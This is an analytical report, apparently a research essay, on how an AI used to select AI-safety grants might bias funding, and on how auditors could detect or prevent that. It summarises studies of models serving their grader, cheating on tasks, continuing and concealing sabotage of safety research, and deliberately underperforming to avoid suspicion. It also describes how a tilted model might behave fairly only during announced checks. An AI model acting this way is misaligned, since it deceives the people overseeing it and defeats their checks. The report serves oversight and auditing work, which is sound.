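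Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs to test whether it was serving its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos, claiming that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. If each copy then does what it was told the grader rewards, the model is serving the grader.

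In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The researchers ran this test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
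|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader on average. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, so they hadn't just become more responsive to authority.

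The effect differs between models. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, but the shift in Kimi K2.5, another open model, rose only from 2 to 15.

These results don't show how the released o3 would behave, because the tested versions had no safety training. They also come almost entirely from coding. The researchers matched the two sets of documents closely, but they can't rule out that something in the wording favoured the grader.

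A model like the late version of o3 might rank grants to suit the staff who rate its rankings. It might also treat an auditor as a grader, and so produce balanced rankings only while an announced check for balance lasted.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat when given ordinary work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The Claude and Grok figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

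| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so general statements about what "AI" does are of little use to a funder choosing a model. In grant selection, cheating might mean reading only a proposal's summary but scoring and confidently reviewing the whole proposal. That would favour applicants who write good summaries, whatever their subject.

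Such shortcuts don't require any opinion about safety research. They may still be a warning about a model's character, because in Anthropic research that InternetUA also cites, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Using several AI reviewers may not help if they can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

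The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with no examples to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A panel of AI reviewers that share notes could pick up a bad scoring habit in the same way, although Vaid tested task solving, not reviewing.

### Hiding a goal from one decision to the next

UK AISI's follow-up also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. The testers had another model begin to undermine a piece of safety research, stopped it partway, and gave the work to the model under test as if that model had done the earlier steps itself. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

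Mythos Preview also tended to conceal what it was doing. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, its private reasoning differed from what it told users in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. The model may be staying consistent with a history it takes to be its own, which is very different from starting to deceive people.

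Models sometimes hide misconduct they began themselves. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

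Each of these cases involves a single task, but a tilt would need concealment across many. The closest evidence comes from the auditing exercises described earlier, where models hid a habit from investigators in many separate conversations. But researchers had planted the habit and trained the models to hide it, so the exercises show that such secrecy is possible, not that it arises by itself.

A long series of decisions gives a model more chances to reveal itself. If it discloses its real reason in a share *r* of its decisions, independently each time, the chance that it never does so in *N* decisions is

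(1 − *r*)ᴺ

The chance that a model gets through 300 decisions without a slip is about 5% if the chance of a slip in each decision (*r*) is 1%, and 74% if *r* is 0.1%. So a model could hide a goal over a whole grant programme only if it almost never slipped, assuming that someone read all its reasoning and recognised any slip.

The o3 versions were far less discreet. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, they wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten decisions would mention the grader is about 97%. But written reasoning doesn't reveal everything. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor that read Claude Opus 4.8's activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

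### What Claude did when offered money

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered a deal to Claude 3 Opus, a model known to mislead its developers in some experiments to avoid tasks it objected to. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Claude could openly object to a task instead of lying, and in some versions an objection came with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf.

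But Claude was just as responsive without the money, when the researchers offered only a chance to bring its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. It may have valued being heard, or it may have learned that a good assistant raises concerns. Either way, the result gives little reason to think that the model wanted a budget.

Other reports of models spending at their own discretion are even less informative about safety research. Transformer mentions anecdotes in which Claude drew fractals when given computing tokens to use as it liked. The agents in zooidfund give to humanitarian campaigns, but the experiment is set up for that. When Transformer's reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, it favoured credibility with people over tangible rewards, but added that it couldn't vouch for its own wants.

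### Different traits in different models

Models that clearly show one of these traits tend to lack another that a deliberate tilt would need. Sonnet 4.5 often objected to safety research, but it did so openly. Mythos Preview concealed much of the sabotage it continued, but it almost never refused safety work and never started sabotaging it. The o3 versions that tried hardest to please their graders often wrote that they were doing so, and they followed what they thought the grader preferred, not a goal of their own. None of these results shows a model covertly favouring or disfavouring certain kinds of safety research to protect itself.

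The evidence is stronger for habits that could cause an unintended tilt. Models favor AI-written prose, respond to the order in which texts are presented, and take shortcuts. Some of these habits appear in current models, and ordinary training could explain all of them. If an auditor found a tilt today, these habits would be the first explanations to check.

The lack of sabotage in tests so far is weaker evidence against a deliberate tilt than it might seem. The tests measure whether a model will spoil a piece of research, but a funder can tilt research without spoiling any project, through its choice of which ones to fund.

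### An experiment with matched proposals

A direct test would give models proposals that differ only in whether the research would constrain the model doing the choosing. For example, two versions of a proposal to train a small classifier that reads an AI agent's actions could have the same staff, budget, method and length. In one, the classifier would block suspicious actions, and in the other it would find wasted steps so that developers could make the agent faster.

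Researchers would then write five copies of each version, each naming a model from a different developer, which makes ten texts per set. All five models would score all ten texts, with a separate session for each text. The researchers would write the texts themselves, in a uniform style, so that a preference for AI prose couldn't affect the result.

For each pair of models, let *g*ᵢⱼ be the score that model *j* gives to constraining model *i*, minus the score it gives to speeding model *i* up. Żatuchin's equation also applies here, with *g* in place of *y*. The term *a*ᵢ covers any good reason to constrain model *i* in particular, such as its wide use, and *b*ⱼ covers how highly model *j* rates control research in general. A negative γ would mean that models score constraints on themselves lower than those two terms can explain.

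The faster-agent version controls for the possibility that models react to seeing their own name. Żatuchin cites a study in which merely labelling a text as the judge's own changed its score. Any such reaction should affect both versions about equally, so comparing them should cancel it out.

With five models, there are 120 ways to assign which judge counts as "self". The chance that γ would be most negative under the true assignment by luck alone is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. With three models there are only six assignments, so even a perfect result would occur by luck 17% of the time.

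The researchers would also want a separate result for each model. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the smaller tilt in the worked example, at the usual 5% significance level. If a model's scores for two versions of the same proposal have a correlation of 0.8, the researchers would need about 125 sets. That comes to 1,250 texts and 6,250 scores, a modest amount of work for AI systems.

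People should score the same texts without knowing the study's purpose, and no one should see two versions from the same set. Their scores would show whether constraining one model really is more valuable than constraining another. Human scoring is the expensive part of the study. If reviewers agreed as little as UKRI's did, reading each text once would take 1,250 reviews and reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

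The pattern of scores would help to separate the possible causes.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Models and people all give low scores to constraining model A | The research on A is less valuable |
| All the models give low scores to constraints on any model, but people don't | A shared tilt against control research, perhaps unintended |
| Only model A gives low scores to constraints on A | A self-protective tilt, or a learned rule about conflicts of interest |
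| A model's scores change when researchers tell it what staff prefer | Working for the grader |
| No difference | No tilt under these conditions |

The researchers could test the grader explanation by running the experiment twice more, telling the models first that the staff favour control research and then the opposite. They could also mix the texts into a past grant round and ask each model to choose a full list of awards. Hundreds of choices by one model would show whether its lean and its stated reasons stay the same from batch to batch.

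A model that recognised the experiment might score more evenly than it would in a real round, so finding no difference wouldn't rule one out in real rounds. A clear difference would also need careful interpretation, because a model might mark down research on itself for the reason Sonnet 4.5 gave, that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training. The scoring form should therefore let a model cite a conflict of interest and leave the proposal to people.

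## How could a tilt be detected or prevented?

An auditor who suspects a tilt can start by comparing the success rates of applications on different subjects in the programme's records. In the earlier worked example, 60 equally good applications in each of two subjects competed for 40 grants, and the larger tilt (a quarter of a standard deviation) reduced the number of monitoring grants from 20 to 15.

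### How many applications an auditor needs

One such round wouldn't settle much, because luck can produce the same split. The auditor needs roughly this many applications in each subject:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. Detecting the larger tilt, with success rates of about 42% and 24%, takes about 105 applications per subject. Detecting the smaller tilt, a tenth of a standard deviation, takes about 660. With only 60 per subject, the auditor would notice the larger tilt 56% of the time and the smaller one 13% of the time.

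Figures from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports a lot of AI safety work, give an idea of how long this would take. The fund made 327 grants in the 16 months to April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, so it received about 55 applications a month. If a quarter of them were on monitoring and another quarter on the comparison subject, the larger tilt would show up after about eight months and the smaller one after four years, which is longer than most programmes would keep the same AI model.

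Auditing a selective programme takes even more data. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small-grants programme run by a blogger funded 42 of 654 applications. At that success rate, about 6%, the auditor would need roughly 265 applications per subject to notice even the larger tilt.

Scores are more informative than decisions because they also show how close each rejected application came to being funded. If the programme keeps the AI's score for every application, including the rejected ones, the auditor needs only about 63 applications per subject to detect the larger tilt and 390 to detect the smaller.

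The auditor should also choose the comparisons in advance. An auditor who checked each of Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one apparent tilt in a fair programme. A stricter threshold for each comparison solves this but nearly doubles the number of applications needed.

### When one subject really has better proposals

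These calculations assume that the proposals in both subjects are equally good, which nobody knows. The auditor sees only a total:

gap in scores = gap in merit + tilt

If monitoring proposals scored half a standard deviation lower than others, the AI might have marked them down, or they might have been weaker. More applications would give a more precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't show how much of it came from each cause. The test can also miss a tilt. If the monitoring proposals were half a standard deviation better, a tilt of the same size against them would equalise the success rates, and the programme would pass.

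An auditor can avoid this problem by having two scorers assess the same documents. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) compared two models' scores for published journal articles. Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. Because both models scored the same articles, merit can't explain the difference. At least one model must be biased, but the comparison doesn't show which. Each model also favoured different topics when it read full articles than when it read only titles and abstracts. A funder that uses one model to screen short forms and later score full proposals could therefore have a different tilt at each stage.

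### Blind re-scoring by people

People can serve as the second scorer. The auditor draws a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, and gives them to reviewers who don't know the AI's scores, its reasons or the outcome. The auditor then puts both sets of scores on the same scale, subtracts the human score from the AI's for each application, and compares the average difference across subjects. This removes the effect of merit as long as the AI's and the reviewers' scores respond to it about equally.

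The sample has to be fairly large because the AI and the reviewers will often disagree for reasons unrelated to the subject. If their scores correlate at 0.19, as Gemma's did with a single UKRI reviewer's, the auditor needs about 100 applications per subject to detect the larger tilt and 640 to detect the smaller. A more accurate AI would be easier to audit. At a correlation of 0.6, the auditor would need 50 applications per subject to detect the larger tilt.

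Two hundred extra reviews would cost perhaps £15,000, assuming each takes three hours at £25 an hour. That is modest for a programme that makes 40 sizeable grants a round, though finding the reviewers may be harder than paying them. The check would rarely be practical for detecting the smaller tilt.

The reviewers should work from the original applications, since an AI summary could pass on the tilt they are looking for. People should also sort the applications by subject before anyone looks at the scores. The sample must be unpredictable, so that any decision might be checked.

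If the AI and the reviewers disagree, that doesn't prove the AI is wrong, because the reviewers can be tilted too. Asking reviewers from several research communities helps, since they are less likely to share the same preferences.

### Planting faults in proposals

An auditor can also alter a proposal in a known way and see how the AI's review changes. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* to test whether models notice weaknesses. They took six real computer science applications to EPSRC and devised 42 kinds of fault, such as an inflated budget, a missing team member or a timeline too short for the work. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to review the damaged versions.

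The model reviewed the whole application at once, reviewed it section by section, or played a panel of five characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, with a chair combining their reviews. Three other models then judged, by majority vote, whether each review had criticised the planted fault.

Across more than 7,000 tests, the reviews caught only 21.2% of the faults. The table shows detection rates calculated from the study's counts, with half credit for a partial catch.

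| What the researchers damaged | Whole application | Section by section | Panel of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Expected impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The model did best on fit with the call, but for that test the researchers had altered the call, not the proposal. They suspect the model had seen many calls in training and could recognize when one looked odd. It never flagged the removal of acronym explanations, perhaps because models are good at inferring the meaning of unclear terms.

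The scores were also unstable. When the model reviewed whole applications, real differences between the applications accounted for only 14% of the variation in scores, and most of the rest was noise between repeated runs. Reviewing by section raised that share to 50%. An auditor should therefore score each document several times and average the results. For whole-application reviews, averaging ten runs would raise the share from 14% to about 62%.

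These figures come from testing one small model on six proposals from one university, so they are weak evidence of what today's best models would miss. Some of the faults were also more extreme than real ones. But the method needs very few proposals, which is useful to a funder that can't share confidential applications.

To look for a tilt, an auditor could plant the same faults in monitoring proposals and in proposals on another subject. Adding an unexplained 30% to the budget, for example, should cost both about the same number of points. The measure is

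*D* = (clean score − faulty score) for monitoring − (clean score − faulty score) for the other subject

If *D* is clearly above zero, the AI penalizes the same fault more heavily in monitoring proposals. The proposals' merit doesn't affect *D*, because the auditor compares each proposal with its own undamaged version. The auditor would need about 290 tests per subject to tell a detection rate of 20% from one of 30%. Seven proposals with 42 faults each would be enough, but more proposals would be better because faults in the same proposal aren't fully independent.

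This test detects double standards but misses a flat penalty. If an AI took a quarter of a standard deviation off every monitoring proposal's score, the clean and faulty versions would lose the same amount, and *D* would be zero. To find a flat penalty, the auditor has to vary the subject while keeping the quality fixed, as in the earlier experiment with matched proposals, or use blind re-scoring.

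An auditor can also add test proposals to a live round. Suppose an expert panel has already rated 20 monitoring proposals as strong, their authors agree to resubmit them, and a fair AI screen should pass 90% of them. Such a screen would reject six or more only about 1% of the time. The auditor should submit similar proposals on other subjects at the same time, to check whether the screen is simply poor at recognising good work. Staff would need to withdraw the test proposals before awarding grants, so that no real applicant loses funding to them.

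All these tests depend on being able to run the same AI again. A programme should keep the exact instructions, the model version and every score, and make sure the model stays available after its developer replaces it.

### Budgets that people set

If people decide in advance how much each subject receives, a lean between subjects has no effect. In the worked grant round, they could reserve 20 grants for monitoring and 20 for the other subject. The AI could still mark down every monitoring proposal by the same amount, but that wouldn't change their order, so the same 20 would win. A fixed budget also stops applicants from drifting away from a neglected subject, because the number of grants for it stays the same. The rules should require the programme to spend unused money on the same subject later. Otherwise, the AI could reject most monitoring proposals as not good enough and return the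 funds.

Fixing the budget for each subject doesn't prevent a tilt within a subject. The AI could still spend the entire interpretability budget on work on small models, and the entire evaluation budget on leaderboards. People could divide the money more finely, but each part would attract fewer proposals, and the AI would soon have little to choose from.

Giving each subject its own budget lowers the quality of funded work when one subject has weaker proposals. If monitoring proposals were half a standard deviation weaker in one round, the weakest one funded would be that much worse than the weakest one funded in the other subject. Setting the budgets also takes judgment, and the people who set them would build any tilt of their own into the programme.

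A reserved budget may not be enough if a subject has already gone without money for years. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe one researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers and another who wants to study a popular English-language system. The second has data and early results, so a panel can reasonably call that project more feasible. If panels always do so, past neglect will keep the first language poorly studied. Trattner and LaRosa suggest small preparation grants for worthwhile questions that can't yet produce a competitive application. A funder that discovered a tilt against monitoring research could use such grants to rebuild the field.

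### Barring the AI from decisions about itself

Funders don't normally let reviewers judge their own projects. A similar rule would bar an AI from deciding on research about itself or its likely successors. Applicants could list the models they plan to study, and staff could send any proposal that names the AI or a closely related model to human reviewers. If 80 of 800 proposals named one, people would have to assess a tenth of the total.

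The scope of such a rule is hard to set. A method that a team develops on a small open model may later work on the AI that chose the grants, and control research could constrain almost any model. A narrow rule would miss this work, but a rule broad enough to include it would cover most oversight research and leave the AI little to do in a safety programme. A reasonable compromise might be to bar the AI from decisions on any proposal that names a model from the same developer, and to have people re-score a larger sample of the other oversight proposals.

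The barred proposals also need their own budget. If they had to compete for whatever money remained, the AI could reduce their share by recommending more of the other proposals.

### More than one scorer

A programme can combine scores from several unrelated models and a human panel, so that no single scorer settles the result. Suppose three scorers agree with one another about as much as UKRI's reviewers do, and only one has the larger tilt. Averaging their scores would change the split of grants from 25 and 15 to about 23 and 17. The tilt's effect on the split roughly halves, rather than shrinking to a third, because the scorers' random disagreements partly cancel when averaged. This brings the scores closer together, so the remaining tilt has more influence.

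Separate scores may be more useful for finding a tilt than for diluting it. If two models and a panel rate monitoring proposals about as highly as other proposals, but the third model consistently rates them lower, the auditor knows to examine that model. But a tilt that all the models share would remain.

When one model plays several characters, they don't count as separate scorers. In Thorne and colleagues' study, a panel of five characters played by one model caught no more faults than a single review by the same model, even though the panel used far more computing.

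The scorers also need to work separately, since AI agents readily copy behaviour that they have seen others get away with. Extra models add little to the cost, but the human panel is expensive. A funder that can't afford the panel for every application could use it for those on which the models disagree.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, a programme draws grants at random from the applications it judges good enough, so an AI that scores the applications can't put its preferred projects at the top. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have used partial lotteries.

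The AI can still keep applications out of the draw, so the protection depends on how many qualify. The table applies the larger tilt to the worked grant round. The last two columns show how far the average funded project would exceed the average applicant in merit, in standard deviations and ignoring the tilt. "Weak scores" correlate with merit at 0.26, as Gemma's did with the reviewers' average.

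| Who enters the draw | Grants (favoured subject, monitoring) | Merit with perfect scores | Merit with weak scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draw, top third win | 25, 15 | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| Top half | 24, 16 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Top 80% | 22, 18 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Everyone | 20, 20 | 0 | 0 |

A lottery among the top-scoring half of proposals barely reduces the tilt. A lottery among the top 80% removes more than half of it but gives up most of the benefit of scoring. That loss is smaller when the scores are less accurate, so lotteries make the most sense where nobody can judge proposals well.

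The usual form of lottery can also choose a weaker proposal over a clearly better one because both passed the threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* argues that a fair rule shouldn't allow this.

A funder can also replace the AI's screening with a lottery. If it had 800 applications and enough reviewers for 200, it could draw the 200 at random. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study of a German programme in which holding the lottery before peer review was associated with a higher share of women and lower estimated costs.

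A small lottery among rejected applications would also help an auditor. If a programme gave 10% of its grants to randomly chosen proposals that the AI had turned down, people could later compare their results with those of the projects the AI chose. With four such grants a round, it would take years to learn anything, but the lottery would provide evidence of what rejected projects would have achieved, which an ordinary programme lacks.

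### Published reasons and appeals

If a programme publishes all its rejections with reasons, outsiders can look for patterns and check whether the AI applies the same objection to every subject. Publishing reasons can take little work. Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source software, posted an AI's review of one application about 50 minutes after it was submitted, with a reason for each criterion (*Deep Funding*, 2025).

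Published reasons make inconsistency easier to find, but they may not be the real reasons for a decision, and a well-written explanation for every rejection may reassure people who should be checking how often each subject gets funded. Publication can also hurt applicants, who may not want rivals to read their ideas or employers to learn that they were rejected. Even among the Long-Term Future Fund's successful applicants, 52 of 327 asked it not to publish a report on their grant. A programme could publish anonymised reasons and success rates by subject, and give the full files to an auditor.

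Appeals work well against obvious mistakes, and CRANE promised to reassess every application after complaints about its AI triage. They are less effective against a tilt, which mainly affects proposals near the cutoff, where rejection is always plausible. In the worked grant round, the AI rejects 45 monitoring proposals, only five of them because of the tilt, and no team could show that its own proposal was one of the five. A better rule would let a group of applicants request an audit of the decisions across their whole subject.

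Delays also matter, because an applicant who wins an appeal a year later may have already left the field. Trattner and LaRosa cite a study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose applications had fallen just above or just below the funding cutoff. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below, partly because those below were less likely to apply again.

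### Limits on money an AI earns

If an AI receives money under a deal, people can veto its grants, cap them, or both. A veto can stop a harmful grant, but it can't make the AI fund research it has neglected. A rule forbidding the AI to spend money in ways that raise takeover risk has the same weakness.

People could limit how far the AI's choices shape the field by capping its share of funding, for example at 10% of the money in any area of safety research. The AI could still influence more than that if other funders saw its grants and moved their own money elsewhere. People could prevent most of this by setting the proportions in which the AI divides its safety spending. Barring it from funding safety research would be simpler still.

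Each restriction makes the money less valuable to the AI and so weakens the deal. People should state the limits before the AI agrees, because adding vetoes afterwards would give later AIs less reason to believe people's promises.

### Lightcone Commons

The Lightcone Commons platform applies some of these ideas to a group of funders mostly interested in AI safety. As Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons*, applicants answer four questions, and a screening team reads and tags every application. Evaluators then rank the projects they would fund, and funders rank the evaluators they trust, the projects they like, or both. Funders see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money.

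Funders who want the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would support it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the rest. Nobody can block a grant someone else wants to make. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and by November 2026 the platform had decided those grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*.

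Giving no evaluator a veto is good protection against a tilt, because an evaluator who avoids monitoring research can't stop others from funding it. But the others then pay more. If five equally funded evaluators split a $1 million monitoring project, each pays $200,000. If one declines, the other four pay $250,000 each and have less left for other projects.

Rejected applications also remain visible. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that funders, evaluators and people with budgets for quick grants can see applications by default, so any of them could have people re-score a random sample without asking for special access.

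The main gap is that no evaluator has to assess every application. If no evaluator covers a subject, its applicants get no money, even though nobody decided against them. The rule has good reasons behind it. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi (2026), one of the evaluators, recalls that the latest round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an older programme with a similar process, had more than 200 applications, and says that nobody could keep track of them all. He plans to ignore applications outside his main interests.

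AI systems may affect which applications people overlook. The platform gives evaluators AI tools and a generous budget for language models, and lets them work however they like. This freedom helps if they use different models and instructions. But if most of them ask the same model which applications deserve attention, their otherwise independent judgments will start from the same list.

Funders may not look closely either. Habryka estimates that a funder with a trusted evaluator can make a final decision in two to three hours, compared with about 50 hours for someone who reads applications and chooses projects directly. Most busy donors will presumably take the quicker route, so seeing evaluations in advance is a safeguard only if somebody reads them. The platform could help by showing funders which subjects received no evaluations.

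### Deep Funding

Deep Funding gives AI systems a much larger role. It divides money among open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment* explains the idea with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to mark but time for only 100. AI models predict her marks for all 1,000, and the models whose predictions best match the 100 she has marked can grade the rest.

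In a trial in late 2025, experts made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Thirty models competed to predict these comparisons, and the winning model's predictions determined how the money was divided. The trial also tested a market in which people and AI models bet on how the experts would value each project. In the next round, worth $350,000, the prices in such a market determine each project's share, and traders profit if their estimates are closer to the jury's view than the market price is.

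The jury doesn't have to assess every project. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta argue that traders have to price every project carefully if they don't know which ones the jury will check. Anyone who doubts a price can also pay for the jury to examine it. A model that undervalued one kind of project would lose money to traders who noticed. That could correct an unintended tilt, but an AI with a hidden goal might accept the loss to maintain its tilt.

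The protection covers only part of the process. The winning model from the trial also chose 80 of 201 new candidates for the round, and people then removed 27 of those. The 121 that the model left out had no market price for anyone to challenge. Model builders had also traded only about $1,500 by the time the organisers reported on the round, so the prices probably still depended heavily on the starting values, which came from the same model.

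The human check had weaknesses too. Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. About 20 people completed the full process in the later round, and most of the useful data came from asking jurors personally or sitting down with them.

To make the task easier, the app showed jurors an AI-written summary of each project, which was the feature they liked best, and an AI's suggested answer. The AI was instructed, when making suggestions, to disagree with an existing set of weights less than 10% of the time. A juror who followed the suggestions would mostly confirm those weights, so these judgments can't serve as a blind check. The app could collect each juror's own answer before showing the suggestion.

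This method would be harder to apply to research grants, because grant reviewers have to guess what a project will achieve, while Deep Funding's jurors compare software that people already use. The part most worth copying is the random check by people who haven't seen the AI's answer.

### Are human funders any better?

Human funders have tilts of their own. The Dutch study found that the narrow winners' later success didn't come from doing better research after the first grant. Having been funded before seemed to count in their favour. People also have conflicts of interest. Deep Funding's organisers added their own software to the list of projects eligible for money. Stan points out that Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that much of the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies'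 stock-market listings. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, but an auditor would rightly worry about an AI with the same ties.

People don't always have time to read carefully, either. *ACX Grants Results 2025* says that the programme turned down some great ideas because it couldn't examine them in enough depth. Thorne and colleagues note that UKRI's major schemes often take more than 18 months from start to finish. But the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days, so human review doesn't have to be that slow.

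A funder could also limit the number of applications so that people can read them all. Salmon describes an earlier review for UKRI, which found that when a funder caps applications from each university, the universities have to choose which ones to send and may have less experience of selection than the funder. The same tilt could then arise at many universities, where the funder can't see it.

People and an AI differ mainly in how their biases add up. Suppose ten reviewers each lean for or against monitoring research by about 0.25 standard deviations, in random directions. If each reads a tenth of the applications, their leans will mostly cancel, leaving an overall tilt of about 0.08 standard deviations. A single AI with a lean of 0.25 that reads every application will leave a tilt of the full 0.25. But people from the same small field may lean the same way, and then adding reviewers won't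 help much.

An AI is easier to test for bias than a human reviewer. Thorne and colleagues could run thousands of reviews of altered proposals, while a person would remember one version when reading the next. If the tests reveal a bias, the programme can change the instructions or the model, which is quicker than changing the habits of a field. But an AI with a hidden goal might behave differently when it recognised a test. Human reviewers can do that too, though few have as much reason to fear what the research might find.

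An AI-directed funder might correct a human tilt. Suppose a panel has marked down monitoring proposals for years because its members trained in other subjects, and a fair AI then replaces the panel. Monitoring grants would rise from 15 to 20, and an auditor who treated the panel's record as normal would conclude that the AI favoured monitoring. Blind re-scoring by the same panel would appear to confirm this. If the staff then adjusted the AI until it agreed with the panel, they would restore the old tilt.

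Deep Funding could have the same problem, because it rewards models for predicting the jury. Yeung and colleagues show that traders who know how the jurors are biased will include that bias in the price. They suggest keeping the jurors' identities secret until trading ends, so traders have to rely on their best estimate of a project's real value.

To tell whether the AI is correcting an existing tilt or adding a new one, an auditor needs a test that doesn't treat either the AI's scores or the human panel's as the standard. The matched proposals described earlier can provide one if the versions differ only in subject and both the AI and a large group of reviewers score them. If the reviewers score the monitoring version lower and the AI doesn't, the panel's record was probably tilted. The funder should then change the instructions it gives its human reviewers and leave the AI's instructions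 unchanged.
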